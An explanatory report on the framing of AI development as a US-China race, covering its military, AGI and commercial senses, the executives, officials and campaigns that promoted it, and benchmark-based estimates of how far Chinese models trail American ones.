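# The AI race with China and the American advantage in innovation

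## What do people mean by an AI race with China?

American officials, executives and commentators often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China. The race argument is the claim that the two countries are competing for supremacy in AI and that American policy should aim to win. Politicians use this argument in disputes over chip sales, data centres, immigration and the regulation of AI companies. People who accept it disagree about whether the United States is ahead and, if so, what keeps it ahead.

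On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released a model called Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened the next day with the line "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." The US Department of Commerce still maintained on 27 July that the United States was ahead, according to the Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026), an opinion article that disagreed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had made a stronger claim in autumn 2025, after government testers compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. "American AI dominates," he said in a statement that NIST, his department's standards agency, published. In September 2026 he filled a day of a G20 gathering in North Carolina with executives he called "the great American technologists of our time" and asked them to explain to other countries how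 to take part, according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026).

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Donald Trump on technology, has expressed both alarm and confidence about the race. He called Kimi K3's results "concerning" and wrote of American attempts to regulate AI, "This is how you lose the AI race." But in a statement published in Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he predicted that the United States would win if it kept to Trump's policies in favour of innovation, infrastructure, energy and exports. In his view, whether American companies lead depends on how much freedom the government gives them.

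These remarks mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Here, a model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or images, and a general-purpose model handles many kinds of task. Some writers on AI governance include potential danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, uses "frontier AI" for highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities.

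"Race" is the looser word, and speakers often use it in several senses at once. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana called AI "not just an economic race, national security race" but a moral one (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Calling the race moral gives a reason to want one side to win, but it is hard to see how anyone would tell who had won it. Three other contests differ in what the winner would gain: stronger armed forces, lasting dominance through an AI far beyond human ability, or most of the world's users as customers.

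### Military systems and the term "arms race"

In the military contest, each government puts AI into weapons, intelligence work and cyber operations, partly because it expects the other to do so. Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution think tank, told a House committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for defence and attack (Chan 2026). Winning would mean having forces that could deter or defeat the other side. The contest has no set end, because each advance gives the other side a reason to respond.

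Small leads may still matter. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke at the same event as Banks and gave the example of a model that finds security holes in software. A country that gets such a model six days before its rival can use that time to fix its own software, but if the rival gets it first, it can use those days to attack.

Some officials use the term "arms race" for all AI competition. The United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says in a clip that opens the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). Many scholars reject that usage. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports that even these tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. The main reason is that AI has uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons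 are a narrow class of military hardware. Hatz cites only a couple of works directly as evidence of this agreement.

The distinction affects what to expect from the rivalry. A missile is useful only against an enemy, and each one a country builds makes its rival less secure. A model that helps a Chinese laboratory find a drug takes nothing from American patients and may help them. Private companies also do much of the research and development in AI, so governments would find it harder to direct the competition or halt it by agreement than they would with a weapons programme.

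Writers often call the wider rivalry a "technology race". Hatz describes a model of such a race by Stafford and colleagues that draws on nuclear rivalry and competition over patents. In the model, states face the security dilemma of nuclear rivalry, weighing the power they could project against the risk of catastrophe. The outcome is also uncertain and the reward for arriving first is large, as in competition over patents. Barnhart, another scholar in the review, looks to the Space Race between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which prestige drove much of the effort.

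Scholars accept that a technology race in AI could include an arms race in its military applications. The two are hard to separate in practice because the same program, in Mast's example, can be used to repair software or to attack it. "Arms race" is therefore a reasonable description of certain uses of AI, but not of the models themselves or the industry that makes them.

### The race to AGI

Much of the urgency in Washington and Silicon Valley comes from a different picture, in which one country reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the others. AGI is AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. In this story, the country sets its AGI to work on improving itself, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which runs at the speed of machines, not human programmers. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, soon follows,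 and its owner can break into any bank, power grid or encrypted system. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, set out this story in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* in order to reject it.

The prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes a 2025 letter by Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, that describes two routes to such an advantage. A superintelligence might cripple an enemy's military command through cyberattack, or it might keep improving itself until no rival's science could catch up. In the fastest scenarios, an AI that reaches a certain level of ability becomes superintelligent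 within weeks or even hours.

The race to AGI is the only one of the three with a finish line, and if this account is right, finishing a close second brings very little benefit. It is less clear where the finish line is. R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, said on the Brookings podcast that nobody will get a memo when AGI arrives, and that one could argue a form of it already has. Definitions also vary. Graylin's definition requires AGI to be only as smart as the average person, which is a lower bar than matching a skilled human.

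Graylin's main objection is that intelligence does not bring omniscience. New knowledge requires data, tools and experiments, and experiments take time even when a very intelligent machine designs them. This is a serious obstacle to sudden dominance in fields such as medicine or manufacturing. It is less of an obstacle in software and mathematics, where a machine can check much of its own work. The objection is therefore weaker for cyberattacks, the fastest of the supposed routes to dominance, because they rely largely on software.

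Wang doubts that the United States could monopolize superintelligence, though he does not dismiss the idea of superintelligence itself. He expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs achieve it, much as the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. The disagreement is then about what the leader could do, and would be willing to do, before the follower caught up. If turning superintelligence into dominance took longer than that, the lead would not be decisive.

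Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points out that the history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference in the Cold War. Roggeveen therefore thinks that whether AI looks like a race depends on how powerful a weapon people expect it to be, and on whether they think the two countries are struggling for survival or competing for advantage over the long term. Chan told Congress that China's government may not be pursuing AGI at all.

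### The commercial contest

Lutnick wants the "American technology stack", the layers of chips, data centres, models and applications that together make up AI services, to succeed around the world. Winning this contest would mean that people, companies and governments elsewhere build on one country's products, pay for them and come to depend on them. The contest has no fixed end, because customers can switch suppliers, though switching gets harder once they have built on a supplier's equipment. Edelman cites 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, as a warning. The United States rolled it out widely, but its national security officials still despaired at relying on hardware made elsewhere.

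American and Chinese companies tend to seek users in different ways. A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it learns in training. Nusca (2026), in *What will the White House do about China’s new AI models?*, describes them as internal "tweaks" that help turn an input into an output, and Kimi K3 has trillions of them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, and customers use the model over the internet, often for a fee. Edelman compares a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. He adds that there are degrees of openness, since a company may publish the weights but withhold the training data.

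The two approaches succeed by different measures. Chan told Congress that American companies earn far more revenue directly from their models, while Chinese open-weight models have won over cost-conscious developers. Axios argued in July that many buyers might prefer a model that is close to the best but costs less and runs on their own machines. Edelman has heard Europeans worry that Washington could cut off their access to American models, and that Chinese technology carries security risks they cannot detect.

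### The central question

All three contests raise the question of whether China's rapid progress in AI outweighs the advantage the United States gets from its innovators and the universities, capital, openness and immigrant talent that support them. Evidence can answer parts of this question, though no single test could answer all of it.

The most obvious part is the size of the present gap. One measure is the capability lag, the number of months the best Chinese model takes to match the measured level of the leading American models. The lag depends on which ability is tested. Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that users see. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, placed the same model significantly below the most recent frontier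 models at cyber tasks, which include writing programs that exploit software flaws. That assessment was preliminary and covered only cyber abilities. Optimists and pessimists could therefore each cite a real result about the same model in the same month.

The direction of the gap is separate from its size, since a country can be well ahead and still be losing ground. A single release is weak evidence of a trend. Graylin notes that benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, get a new leader every week or two. The size and direction of the gap together determine how much room the United States has for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances so that safety work can keep up. The usual objection to pacing is that China would not slow down too.

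It is harder to establish what sustains each side, but one factor is compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. American export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which makes compute scarcer there. Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese labs in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the longer run.

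In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. Anthropic, an American AI company, has accused Moonshot and other Chinese labs of doing this on an industrial scale. If Chinese progress rests mainly on American chips and American models' answers, a narrow gap overstates China's independent strength. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* argued that distillation recovers only part of the training process, and that Washington should therefore cut off the American compute on which Chinese companies rely for the rest. Chan agrees that the distillation campaigns are serious but argues that they do not fully explain the quality of Chinese models, because Chinese labs have also published innovations of their own.

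On the American side, the disputed cause is innovation culture, the habits and institutions (free inquiry, risk capital, tolerance of failure, openness to immigrants) that supposedly produce original work. People who credit it with the American lead disagree about what threatens it. After Kimi K3 appeared, Sacks blamed regulation and the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that excessive regulation was the reason, and suggested working with China instead. These explanations can be checked against different evidence, such as the movement of researchers in Khosla's case.

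The remaining question is whether invention or adoption matters more. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across an economy, and a country can be good at inventing technology but weak at diffusion, or the reverse. Chan told Congress that the United States would be clearly ahead if only computing power and reaching AGI mattered, but that China is running several other races, in efficiency, in adoption and in putting AI into physical machines. People who expect a decisive strategic advantage consider invention at the frontier most important, while those who expect AI to resemble electricity put diffusion first. James Lindsay, who interviewed Graylin, doubted that anyone had ever won the electricity race. Wang prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which includes both good models and their spread through society. He thinks the United States needs more electric power, a revived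 manufacturing base, and companies and workers who can use the technology to achieve this.

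## Who has promoted the race argument in Washington, and why?

Technology executives, defence contractors, security officials and researchers who expect AGI soon have made the race argument in Washington since 2017. Some stood to gain contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. Others feared what an authoritarian government would do with very powerful AI, and would probably have made the argument even without a financial interest. Many had both motives, so their statements are weak evidence of why they made it.

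### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, announced the goal of making China the world leader in AI by 2030. Some Americans saw this as the start of a new period of technological competition, according to *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (2020). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, also dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017. The contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon said in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the contest mattered at least as much as the space race.

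Technology companies began using the race argument to oppose regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and warned that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer describes as a stunt to court the Chinese government. His change in stance looks opportunistic, although China had published its AI plan in the meantime. The AI Now Institute's *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley* quotes Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who co-founded the institute, calling the industry's warnings "a really convenient narrative". She thought they made any pause to consider ethics look like a way to lose the race.

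Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he urged private technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States was unprepared for the competition. It recommended more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer describes the commission as full of industry insiders, and some of these proposals would have sent money to companies like theirs. But the export controls would have reduced American equipment makers' sales, so commercial interest does not explain all the recommendations well.

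The Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. WIRED, as cited by Transformer, traced the key work on the controls to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for Schmidt's commission and had earlier studied existential risk, or threats to humanity's survival, at Oxford.

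Accounts differ on when AGI became central to this policy. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, dates the shift to 2021 and 2022, when a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI narrowed to the fear that China would reach AGI first. Transformer agrees that AGI was part of the reason for the controls, but places the main change after ChatGPT's release. Key officials then became more worried about AGI, and policy circles took up the ideas that it was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever had it first would dominate. By this account, the government chose the controls, its main tool, before the strongest argument for them became popular.

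By the end of Biden's term, both parties were making the race argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Biden's farewell address, in which he warned that AI needed safeguards and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China." At the same hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

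### The case for getting there first

*Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, are 2024 essays that give reasons for democracies to reach powerful AI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying view the "dominance doctrine". It holds that self-improving AI would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps including missile defences good enough to cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that the leader could then stop every other AI programme by threat or force.

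If the doctrine is right, it matters a great deal which government gets there first. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. People living under it could not expect to outlast or overthrow it, as others have done with earlier dictatorships. Anyone who accepts even a modest chance of this has a reason to want democracies ahead, whether or not they own shares in an AI company.

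Aschenbrenner thought that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" and called for a trillion-dollar programme of computing and energy infrastructure. To keep the race from ending in war, he proposed that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for rules against the spread of superintelligence. Amodei proposed what he called an entente, in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly while limiting their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries would then have to choose between liberalising to share in the economic benefits and facing a militarily superior alliance.

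Critics often reply that China's government is not trying to build AGI. This is a strong objection to the claim that a race to AGI is already under way, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner's argument that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI later and then mobilise. His argument depends only on China being able to change course quickly. Even Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a prominent critic who calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", concedes that AI could at some point let a front-runner keep its lead indefinitely.

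The doctrine is more vulnerable in its assumption that the winner could control the superintelligence it built. Amadori and colleagues say that supporters disagree on this point with people who expect superintelligence to escape human control. If the second group is right, building superintelligence first would not give a country dominance. The supporters are also less sure of victory than the word "dominance" suggests. Many regard China as a serious contender and present their proposals as ways to improve the odds.

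In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) agrees that AI is too powerful for rivals to have the advantage, but she criticises AI companies for describing the competition as a struggle for survival, because China hears the message too. She suspects that firms selling into a geopolitical conflict, and the venture capitalists behind them, care mainly about profit. But she finds a deep conviction in the early writings of Amodei and Altman that the winner in AI takes everything.

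### The reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Promoters of the race argument have pointed to Chinese models such as R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next day Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that told Trump "America Must Win the AI War." David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke an order that "hamstrung American AI companies". Amodei took R1 as support for a different policy, tighter controls on chip exports to China, for which he has pressed. In an essay responding to DeepSeek, he argued that companies in democracies needed better models than China's.

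The new administration kept the race argument, but some of its officials dropped the belief that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that expecting AGI soon had distracted people and done harm, and that events had now "effectively proven" the expectation wrong. If the race is not a race to AGI, there is less reason to cut off China's chip supply, and Sacks came to define winning as having the world run on American technology.

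Kimi K3 caused similar alarm in July 2026. South Korean and Taiwanese share indexes closed more than 6% down and Japan's fell 4%, according to *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026). American shares moved less, with Nasdaq futures down 1.6% and Nvidia down just over 2% before trading opened. Gordon (2026) compared the episode to the DeepSeek shock of January 2025 in his headline, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*.

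Investors and officials worried about different things. Gordon wrote that K3 might undermine the belief that American firms could stay ahead just by outspending Chinese ones on computing power. Axios likewise described a threat to American labs' prices, to their valuations and to the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Shareholders could lose money on all three even if American models remained the best. The falls in share prices are therefore evidence of doubt about the industry's profits, but only weak evidence that traders thought China was winning.

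Politicians and commentators used K3 to support positions they already held. Sacks and Khosla blamed regulation and immigration policy, and Constantin reported that Gary Marcus used the release to question a trillion dollars of American investment in AI. A week after the release, CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) described calls for Trump to respond because many companies preferred cheaper Chinese models to more powerful American ones.

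### What "When the Chips Are Down" found

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most direct study of the argument's promoters. It traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to advance their policies. Liu's history in Transformer, which draws on this study, compares public statements from congressional testimony, newspaper advertisements, essays and submissions to the government with the speakers' contracts, investments, donations and former jobs.

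Companies have used the race argument to support conflicting policies. They have invoked it both for and against export controls, and to justify military partnerships and lighter regulation. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and bring it into every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. In separate work, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, concluding that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

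Evidence of this kind can show who used the argument, when, what they were asking for, and whether they would have benefited from getting it. It cannot show that they were insincere, because a company that truly feared China would also mention China often and think its own growth was part of the answer. It also cannot show how much difference the argument made, because Congress might have approved some of the same spending without it.

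Private remarks and choices that lose a company money are better evidence of motive than a count of mentions. The New Yorker reported that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch," but that is one person's judgement of one episode. If a company gave up revenue for the sake of the race, that would suggest its concern was sincere.

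Transformer has its own interests here, which it discloses. Hashim edits it, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded some of the research centres that shaped Biden's policy and has close links with Anthropic. Liu includes these connections in her account of who influenced Washington, so her history is harder to dismiss as an attack on the funder's opponents.

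### Who gains, and what they want

Defence contractors gain most directly from the race argument. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, said that either America or its adversaries would own the technology. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received one worth $249 million in 2022.

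Chip sellers want a larger market, including in China. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Washington had long put national security ahead of selling key technology to rivals, but Phenomenal World (2025) reported that this consensus was breaking down as American technology executives looked abroad for customers. Anthropic, unlike Nvidia, supports the controls, which make chips scarcer for its Chinese competitors. Because the controls both serve Anthropic's commercial interest and address Amodei's stated fears, an observer cannot tell from his support which of the two motivates him.

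Most other model developers have focused on domestic regulation. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran advertisements in 2025 urging Americans to protect their "competitive edge." The project's chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website opposing a California bill on safety testing, which it said would "let China take the lead on AI." AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that mixing economic goals with national security also wins American firms the backing of their own government, and perhaps of other governments that want to join the race.

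Investors can profit from spending on AI whoever wins the policy disputes. Soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone who believed his forecast would invest this way, so the fund is consistent with his being sincere, but he now also gains when others believe the forecast.

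### Paid campaigns

The companies and their backers have spent heavily to spread their views. *Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority." Public First, a rival network whose donors include Amodei, favours tighter regulation.

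Some of the promotion is harder to see. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, an investigation from November 2026, concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles on AI. The reporter, Philip Dowdell, found that shortened links in their posts passed through a tracking address he ties to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. He counted at least two dozen campaigns about AI, which often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or backed the administration's position on chips, including Nvidia's sales to China. One article presented those sales as a step towards American dominance in AI.

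The links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they do not identify the clients. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group with ties to Brockman and to the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Technology investors have also claimed that China is behind local opposition to American data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found the theory spreading among wealthy investors despite a lack of evidence that China pays the activists. Chinese influence operations on the subject do exist. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes how the company banned the ChatGPT accounts of a covert network from China that was campaigning against data centres. However, OpenAI has an interest in getting data centres built, and running fake accounts is different from paying residents to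 protest.

### The public's response

Voters have been less receptive to the industry than Congress has. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two super PAC networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose a single candidate, Alex Bores, in a Democratic primary in New York. The networks then pulled back as anger grew over data centres and the threat to jobs. Sledge compared federal spending records with independent ratings of the races and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

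Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another reason may be that money spent in a safe seat supports someone almost certain to reach Congress. Neither explanation shows what voters think about China. A person can want the United States to stay ahead and still oppose a nearby data centre, or fear losing a job to an American model as much as to a Chinese one.

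## How far behind are China's best AI models?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best publicly available American models. Some popular rankings show almost no gap. The figures differ because testers use different tasks and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

The estimates in months are backward-looking. A tester takes the best Chinese model on a given day, finds the last day when the best American model was no better, and counts the time between the two dates. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time China will need to match today's American models. The forward-looking gap probably matters more for policy, but estimating it requires a forecast, and most published figures are not forecasts.

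### Combining many tests into one score

A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years, because new models soon answer nearly everything on it correctly. So Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. As scaling01 explains, it estimates each model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. This puts models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

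To find the capability lag, Epoch AI repeats the backward count for every day since 2023, treating two models as equal if their scores are within one point. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, has a score of 151.6 in results Epoch AI published that year. The leading American models had stayed at about 150 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out.

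From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and the best Chinese model trailed by an average of seven months. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months and was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

Epoch AI points out that this gap closely resembles the one between open-weight and closed models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Many newer estimates compare open with closed models, so they measure China's lag only indirectly. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months from January to May 2026. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven months because it uses a more generous rule, under which an open model has caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better after allowing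 for uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch's earlier estimate for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so on that comparison the gap had widened slightly.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used a simpler form of item response theory to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The evaluation, published on 1 May, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier. It performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

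The method assumes that each model has one ability, that each task has one difficulty, and that the two are related by this formula:

success probability = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of success is one half. The odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, are e^(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities.

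CAISI rates models on a scale like the one used for chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

The same ratio produces very different gaps on easier and harder tasks. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 61%. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 reaches 99.6%, and the two look almost equal. The results on individual tests follow this pattern.

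| Benchmark | What models do | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve computer security puzzles | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrite software in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
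| FrontierScience | Solve expert-level science problems | 79% | 74% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 99% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 96% | 96% |

None of these gaps is as wide as 93% against 50%. One reason is that the factor of 14 applies to a single task, while a benchmark mixes tasks that both models nearly always solve with others that neither can. Another is that a single ability score averages very uneven results. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but was far behind it on security puzzles, and a gap of eight months describes neither result well.

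### What voters prefer

Visitors to the Arena, a public website, compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), used the ratings from March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The American lead was 39 points, or 2.7%, and Stanford HAI concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

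The 2.7% lead means very little because the rating scale's zero is arbitrary. Percentage comparisons make sense for height or income, where zero means none, but a rating of zero doesn't mean a model has no ability. Only differences between ratings predict how people will vote. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, those predictions would stay the same but the American lead would fall to 1.6%, while subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%.

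On the usual chess rating scale, a 39-point lead means a voter would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but larger than the one in February 2025, when DeepSeek R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1 and votes between them would have split almost evenly.

Two models can be close in user preference but far apart on hard tasks. If both answer a visitor's question well, visitors will vote on style and taste, even if only one of the models could have finished a much harder task. On CAISI's scale, Claude Opus 4.6, which also led the Arena, scored 999, or 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro. That gap implies that Claude Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving a given task, so it would solve 76% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. The comparison is loose because the Arena figure is for a different Chinese model, but it suggests that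 much of the disagreement between the two measures comes from the type of test.

A high Arena rating may partly reflect adaptation to the site. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argue that developers can privately test variants of a model on the site, and that training on Arena-style conversations raises Arena scores. American developers can do this as easily as Chinese ones, so it makes the ratings less reliable without clearly favouring either country.

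### Public tests, private tests and price

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's suite, V4 Pro lagged by eight months. Both sets of results can be accurate. Developers naturally publish the tests on which their models do well, and DeepSeek's report did not feature PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond or ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles, where V4 Pro was weakest.

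The measured gap also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. Once they are, they can leak into training data, and developers can practise on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Epoch AI thinks a plausible reason for such differences is that developers of open models work harder to raise their scores on public tests. This is less serious than cheating, since practice on public tests can produce real skills, but those skills may be narrower than the scores suggest.

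A change to a widely used index in October 2026 had a similar effect. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, revised its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it now comes from tests with private questions or answers. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's newest model, had been three points behind the leader on the old version and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the new version it scored 46, twelve points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and eleven behind GPT-6 Astra. Privacy cannot explain all of the change, because Artificial Analysis also changed the subjects and added a test of scientific research by AI agents, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro did poorly. Another reason for caution about attributing wide gaps to privacy is that DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, whose puzzles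 are public, than on any other test in CAISI's suite.

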